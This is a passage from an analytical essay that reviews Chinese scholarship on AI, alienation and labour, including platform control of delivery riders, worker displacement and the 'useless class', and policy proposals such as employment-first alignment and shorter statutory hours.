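Xiao says that the intelligence paradox is a problem of the social system, not of technology. He points to a conflict between two kinds of value. The more widely people share a technology, the more useful it is to society and the less its owner can charge for it, so a private owner will not share it. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能:统治人类还是服务人类?* ("AI: to rule or to serve human beings?"), agrees that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it, which depends on the mode of production.

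Other philosophers blame the technology more directly. Sun Weiping (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, describes AI as a new external force that dominates people, openly or covertly, because the whole of society rests on it. Chen Wanqiu (2023), in *人工智能时代的劳动方式变革图式* ("How ways of working change in the age of AI"), expects AI to turn against its makers, machines to absorb particular human skills, and alienation to appear everywhere. Chen still believes in liberation but expects the route to it to be indirect.

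Wang Shuixing's 2022 paper in *Marxism Studies*, *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'new confirmation' of Marx's human essence"), rejects this pessimism. Wang argues that AI confirms human nature because it displays human creativity and takes over the dull work that kept people from using it. He dismisses the risks of absolute unemployment and a "useless class" as contrary to fact, and treats the "new alienation" as an episode in historical progress. He also quotes a 2017 book by Xiao on the free time and wider contacts that information technology brings.

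Wang and Xiao disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wang also holds that under capitalism AI makes workers superfluous and exploits them in less visible ways, and he says the technology will not end alienation by itself. But he lists the gig and platform economies among the sources of "free labour" (author's translation), while Xiao sees the workers there as prisoners of an algorithm. Neither studied such workers, but other researchers in China have.

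In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of riders "trapped in the system", which started a national debate. Xiao used a similar image the following year without citing any research. Research from the time partly supports him. Chen Long (2020), in *"数字控制"下的劳动秩序* ("Labour order under 'digital control'"), found that platforms hand management of riders to software and customers, so the company looks less like an employer and riders direct their anger at the app or the customer. Chen also found that this control weakens riders' will to resist and draws them into managing themselves without their noticing, which is close to Xiao's account of willing and hidden exploitation.

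Xiao goes too far, however, when he says that digital workers' free will has almost vanished. Sun Ping, Liang Huibo and Liu Gangping surveyed between 1,028 and 1,264 Beijing delivery riders each year from 2021 to 2023 for *控制之外* ("Beyond control", 2025). The share working for two or more platforms rose from 23.6 to 32.5 per cent. Some riders carry three or four phones to combine orders from competing companies. Others use unauthorised software to grab the best orders, or arrange fake orders with restaurants to collect bonuses. One rider built a following with short videos, set up more than ten chat groups and organised strikes when the platform cut its rates.

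The share of riders in three or more work-related chat groups also rose, from 50.8 to 62.8 per cent. The level is probably lower among riders in general, because the researchers sent out the questionnaire through riders' chat groups and personal contacts. Working for several platforms may show independence, or only that one platform pays too little. Still, riders who organise strikes and deceive the dispatch software know that somebody is controlling them.

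Other fieldwork suggests that managers and riders also affect how the algorithm works in practice. Shu Kairong (2024), in *算法协作* ("Algorithm collaboration"), found that it works through local delivery stations, where managers override automatic dispatch and riders help one another understand the system. Li Yanhao and Su Jun (2022), in *智能技术背景下的新兴自组织形态研究* ("New forms of self-organisation in the context of intelligent technology"), describe riders who adapt to the algorithm together, work around it or seek outside help. Li and Su recommend public legal aid and government guidance of innovation, both of which are possible under private ownership.

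The rising delivery standard shows how the two causes combine. Suppose an app allows 40 minutes for a trip, riders hurry and take 35, and the app makes 35 the new limit. The software doesn't require this rule. A riders' cooperative could use the same data to find dangerous limits and lengthen them, so Xiao is right that the goal comes from the owner. But without the tracking, no owner could tighten the limit so quickly or for so many people at once. A public delivery service with impatient customers might also be tempted to tighten its limits.

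The industry's history also gives Xiao some support. In *中国外卖行业研究报告* ("Research report on China's food delivery industry"), the labour-rights organisation China Labour Bulletin (2023) calls the years of rapid expansion up to 2016 a "golden period" for riders' rights. It dates the squeeze on those rights to 2017–2021, when the companies merged and gained monopoly power. Riders worked through platforms in both periods, so competition between owners seems to matter. However, dispatch software also improved over these years, which may have contributed to the squeeze.

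It also raises a problem for Xiao, because all this happened in a country that calls itself socialist. He could answer that the platforms are private companies, but then a socialist government is not enough to end the capitalist use of AI, and he would need to say what else has to change. His 2022 paper says that monitoring technology under socialism can help build a harmonious society and improve state governance, with audits to keep the profit motive out of algorithms. Such audits might stop a company from manipulating its users, but people would still be monitored, and Xiao doesn't say who would check the state's use of the data.

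Xiao later described harms that depend even less on ownership. In *生成式大模型与知识异化探析* (2024) ("On generative large models and the alienation of knowledge"), he defines knowledge alienation as the process by which knowledge that people created comes to control or weaken them. Large models can cause it in three ways: people lose the ability to produce knowledge themselves, the content of knowledge becomes unreliable, and knowledge loses its value. Cheng Sumei and a co-author (2026), in *生成式搜索引擎的认知殖民及其治理建议* ("Cognitive colonisation by generative search engines and proposals for governing it"), similarly warn about people who rely on a search engine instead of thinking for themselves. A student who lets a model write all her essays gets no practice in writing, whoever owns the model, although a profit-seeking company has a reason to encourage such dependence and a public owner might discourage it.

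## Replacement of workers and the prospect of labour liberation

### The useless class

Ownership matters most in Xiao's theory when AI takes over a whole job, because the displaced worker then depends on whoever owns the machine. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari calls people whom AI leaves without economic use the "useless class". In his 2019 paper, Xiao accepts that capitalism could produce such a class but asks to whom its members would be useless.

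Xiao begins with Marx's point that once a machine can guide the tool, nobody needs to buy the labour power of the workers it replaces. Marx compares these workers to paper money that has gone out of circulation. They no longer produce surplus value, so the owner has no use for them. Xiao thinks AI could go further than factory machinery and leave people with no work at all. But he points out that they would be "useless" only for making capital grow.

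If society as a whole owned the wealth that AI creates, the people it replaced would become a "new useful class" (author's translation). In Xiao's view, they would move to a different kind of work rather than lose work altogether. He quotes the passage in which Marx and Engels imagine hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon, rearing cattle in the evening and criticising after dinner. "Work" would come to include everything that keeps people healthy and helps them develop freely, such as lifelong learning, recreation, exercise and creating knowledge.

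In his 2021 paper, Xiao presents this as a dilemma for capitalism. If companies do not replace workers with AI, the workers remain attachments to a machine and production stays below what is possible. If companies do replace them, the workers lose their jobs and go from being tools to being "not even a tool" (author's translation). He concludes that replacement need not be feared under socialism, because the wealth belongs to everyone, and that communism requires it, because people can develop freely only when machines do the toil. Xiao and Du Qiaoling's 2022 paper is about the link between AI and communism.

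The dilemma leaves out the case in which AI does part of a job and the worker goes home earlier on the same pay. Workers won shorter days under capitalism in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, usually against employers' resistance, so private ownership does not rule this out.

Widening the definition of work would not give replaced workers an income, so Xiao's argument depends on common ownership of the wealth. He also says that these workers lose their social standing and dignity, and it is unclear whether a new definition would restore them. His definition covers both teaching a neighbour's child and lifting weights, but many people want others to need what they do, and lifting weights mainly benefits the person who does it.

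The passage about hunting and fishing also contains a condition that Xiao leaves out of his quotation, namely that society regulates production as a whole. Somebody would still have to decide who does the unpleasant jobs that machines cannot do.

### Soft work and free time

Xiao's 2018 article on the meaning of work distinguished "hard" from "soft" work, and Wang Shuixing develops the distinction. Wang equates hard work with alienated labour, whereas in soft work people mainly follow their own interests. His examples include software development, translation, accounting, online teaching and keeping video-game players company for pay. Soft workers need little more than a computer and data, and usually have no traditional employment contract.

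Wang Shuixing concludes that replaced workers will not become a useless class. He expects that as machines make necessities almost free, more of what people do will be both work and enjoyment, and capitalists will be useless instead. He concedes that some people may lose their jobs in the short term.

His examples don't show that people work for pleasure. A translator who finds jobs online may love languages, or she may have lost a salaried post. Her lack of a contract shows only that nobody has promised her an income next month.

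Wang Tian'en (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* ("Marx and Engels's theory of labour unfolded through information technology"). Marx and Engels seem to contradict themselves by writing both of "abolishing labour" and of labour as a basic human need. Wang argues that the labour to be abolished is repetitive toil, and that as AI takes this over, people keep the creative activity that gives their lives meaning.

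This is a plausible way to reconcile the two remarks, but it makes the future of work depend on AI being limited to repetitive tasks. AI has already gone beyond them in software and mathematics, and one system took under six hours to design chip layouts that would take engineers months. People can still enjoy creative work that a machine does better, as chess players do, but fewer of them may be able to earn a living from it.

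Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) are more cautious. Their paper, *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* ("The limits and validity of labour liberation in the age of AI"), divides liberation into two parts. In material production, it means that no group lives off another's labour. Outside production, it means that people have enough free time to develop as individuals. AI helps with both by raising output and shortening the time needed to produce necessities. But companies try to turn the time saved into surplus labour, as Marx said of factory machinery. In their view, AI only prepares the technical conditions for liberation.

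They see open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, as one source of resistance. They compare open-source communities to the workers' cooperatives that Marx described, where workers use the means of production for themselves. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released several of its tools for training and running models. But they admit that large companies can absorb open-source work because they control the data, computing power and markets.

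The example supports the admission more than it supports the comparison. DeepSeek is a private company, and its engineers don't own it. Anyone can copy the code it publishes, but running a large model still takes expensive chips.

Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo therefore look to the Chinese state to stop private capital from monopolising the technology. They cite a national programme that sends data from the east of China to computing centres in the west, over a network run by the state-owned company China Mobile. Such public infrastructure can weaken a private monopoly, but it does not shorten anyone's working day, and private companies can use it to replace their staff.

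### Jobs and pay in Chinese companies

In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工* ("AI, the structure of human capital and flexible employment"), the Chinese economists Liu Xing, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan (2025) looked for the effects of AI in more than 200 million job adverts posted on over 200 Chinese recruitment platforms between 2014 and 2024. They calculated each company's exposure to AI from how closely the tasks in each occupation resembled those in AI patents. They also searched the adverts for signs of flexible employment, which includes internships, part-time jobs, agency work and outsourcing.

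When a company's exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values vary), the share of its job adverts offering flexible work rose by 1.13 percentage points, about a third of the average share of 3.2 per cent. Companies advertised fewer full-time jobs paying up to 8,000 yuan a month, but more full-time jobs paying above that and more flexible jobs in both pay groups.

The study's explanation is that AI simplifies tasks, so companies can combine it with cheaper temporary staff to replace full-time employees. One of its results supports this only weakly, since higher exposure to AI reduced the number of skills that flexible jobs required by about 0.06, on a list of 35 skills. The evidence for the saving is clearer. Among listed companies, each additional percentage point in the share of adverts for flexible jobs was associated with a fall of 0.356 percentage points in staff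 costs as a share of revenue.

Adverts show what companies were looking for but not how many people they employed, and resemblance to patents does not establish that companies used AI. Still, the study raises a problem for Wang Shuixing's account of soft work. Some of these jobs have the loose contracts that he associates with freedom, but companies offer them largely because they are cheap. The government has also encouraged such jobs. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines to support flexible employment in 2020 and repeated the aim in its 2021 employment plan.

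*人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额* ("AI, companies' market power and labour's share of income"; He Xiaogang and Mao Shenya, 2025) studies how companies divide their income, which is closer to Xiao's concern. It uses 29,467 annual observations of Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022. It measures AI by the number of AI patents a company applied for in a year, and labour's share by what the company paid to and for its employees, divided by revenue.

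On average, employees received 14.64 per cent of revenue. An increase of one standard deviation in AI lowered this share by 0.1966 percentage points, or 1.34 per cent of the average. At an average company with revenue of 1 billion yuan, this would reduce the amount employees receive from 146.4 million to about 144.4 million. This fits Xiao's claim that owners take most of the gains, but the effect is small, and most of the data come from before generative AI.

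The paper attributes the fall to market power, meaning a company's ability to charge prices well above its costs. But taking market power into account shrinks the estimated effect only from 0.0024 to 0.0020, so market power accounts for about a sixth of the effect. A falling share also doesn't mean falling wages, because revenue may grow faster than pay.

The estimated effect was larger where fewer workers belonged to trade unions or had pension insurance. Where protection was stronger, the study found no statistically significant fall. It does not show that the difference between the two groups is significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the difference is real, better protection can limit the damage without a change of ownership, and Xiao's choice between capitalism and common ownership is too narrow.

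### Steering AI towards jobs

Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes changing what companies use AI for. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* ("Guiding AI to create more and better jobs"), Cai (2025) argues that developers should also align AI with China's "employment-first strategy", the official policy of giving priority to jobs.

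His central point is that a company can raise labour productivity, which is output divided by labour, without dismissing anyone. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units. The company can double productivity by making the same 1,000 units with 50 workers or by making 2,000 units with all 100. The second way saves the jobs only if someone buys the extra 1,000 units. Cai recognises this and says that higher productivity must lead to higher incomes and then to new demand.

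China has had good reasons to save labour. Its population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128 per cent between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57 per cent worldwide. By 2023 the country had 1.76 million industrial robots, 41 per cent of the world total. Cai worries that companies will keep replacing workers out of habit even when labour is no longer scarce.

Cai wants the state to openly side with workers, and defends this with John Rawls's thought experiment about people who choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. He argues that such people would protect anyone who might lose a job. He would require humans to make the decision on large-scale dismissals, make retraining a duty of companies and government, and bring gig workers into social insurance.

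More ambitiously, he would expand public services so that households depend less on wages. Employers could then pay lower wages and would gain less by replacing workers. In support, Cai compares 118 countries and regions and finds that government spending is a larger share of the economy in richer ones. But this does not show that labour becomes cheaper for employers, who may have to pay for the services through taxes or insurance contributions.

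Unlike Xiao, Cai leaves the profit motive in place and tries to change what is profitable. This makes his proposals easier to start but easier for companies to evade. A company can describe almost any dismissal as reorganisation, and officials cannot easily tell whether software will assist an employee or replace her.

### Shorter working hours

Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li doubt that new jobs will appear quickly enough. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's capacity for self-learning, its impact on employment and statutory working hours"), Bai Junfei and colleagues (2026) adapt a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model the wage is

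W = (Y / L) × (N − I),

where Y is total output, L is the number of workers and N − I is the share of tasks that only people can do. If people keep 60 per cent of tasks, wages make up 60 per cent of output. If automation lowers this to 50 per cent, output per worker has to rise by more than a fifth before wages rise at all.

In the original model, new tasks can protect workers because people do them better than machines. Bai and colleagues argue that AI learns new tasks faster and more cheaply than people do. If people lose their advantage, wages stop rising even when new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear. That conclusion follows from their assumption about AI, but they present no data on how far the assumption is true.

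Their remedy is to shorten statutory working hours, so that more people share the remaining work. A company that wants the same total hours can then hire more people or pay its existing staff overtime. By the authors' cost formulas, hiring is cheaper when

(θ − 1) × w × H > b,

where θ is the overtime rate as a multiple of normal pay, w is the hourly wage, H is the new working week and b is the weekly fixed cost of each employee, such as insurance and training.

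A company might employ 100 people for 40 hours a week at 50 yuan an hour, with weekly fixed costs of 600 yuan per person. Overtime pays one and a half times the normal rate. If a law reduces the week to 32 hours, the company can maintain its total hours by hiring 25 more people, which brings its weekly costs to 275,000 yuan, or by paying its existing staff overtime, which brings them to 280,000 yuan. It therefore hires. If fixed costs were 1,000 yuan per person, overtime would be cheaper and the law would create no jobs. Bai and colleagues therefore call for stricter limits on overtime, higher overtime pay and lower hiring costs.

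They also want hourly wages to rise, in this example to 62.50 yuan, so that workers do not lose income. The weekly cost of 4,000 hours of work would then rise from 260,000 yuan to 325,000. This 25 per cent increase would give the company a strong reason to buy AI instead. They count this as an advantage because it encourages innovation, but it could also destroy some of the jobs that the reform is supposed to create.

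The proposal nevertheless gives the time saved by AI directly to workers, as Xiao hopes common ownership will. Marx considered a shorter working day the basic condition for human freedom. The paper mentions four-day weeks at about 70 British companies and a planned trial in Spain, but neither tests whether shorter hours protect jobs against AI.

### Who pays in the meantime?

Xiao's remedy depends on who owns the wealth and how society distributes it. The 2019 paper calls for reasonable social institutions, and the 2021 paper says that the only way out is to change the capitalist system. Neither explains how companies would pass into common ownership, which could take decades, or who would support displaced workers until then.

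Even under common ownership, workers replaced by AI could be left without an income. Marx expected people in the first stage of communism, which later Marxists called socialism, to receive goods according to the work they do, with distribution according to need coming later. He provided for a fund for people unable to work, but people whom AI replaces are able to work and have no job. Xiao's claim that socialism need not fear replacement therefore requires a further rule that gives these people an income.

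Cai offers such a rule in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024). He observes that the people who get the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old ones, and suggests that society could redefine some activities as employment and pay for them. Surveys do not count an unpublished writer as employed unless she did at least an hour of paid work in the past week. If society could afford it, Cai says, it could recognise her writing as a job and support her through transfer payments. His proposal is close to Xiao's wider definition of work, but it also provides an income.

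Cai also wants China to build a welfare state with universal benefits, because it will become harder to tell people who cannot find work from people who do not want it. He expects higher productivity to pay for this but does not name a tax. Bai and colleagues object that a tax on AI would drive investment abroad unless all countries imposed it. They also reject a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, as too expensive and a threat to people's right to work. Their plan helps people who still have jobs or can get them, so it cannot replace income support.

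Neither of Xiao's two papers discusses China's private technology companies. The platform owners he names are American: Google, Apple, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. The 2021 paper mentions delivery riders, but not their company or country. The papers therefore do not answer whether a socialist government can prevent the harm while the companies stay private, a question China's delivery platforms had already raised. If it can, regulation is the decisive factor, and capitalist countries can regulate companies too.

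Company data could help to answer this question. The state controlled the company in about 29 per cent of He Xiaogang and Mao Shenya's observations, and they hold state control constant in their main estimate. Estimating the effect of AI separately for state-controlled and private companies would come closer to testing Xiao's theory. State control is not the common ownership he has in mind, but if AI reduced labour's share equally in both groups, he would need to explain what public ownership must include besides a change of owner.
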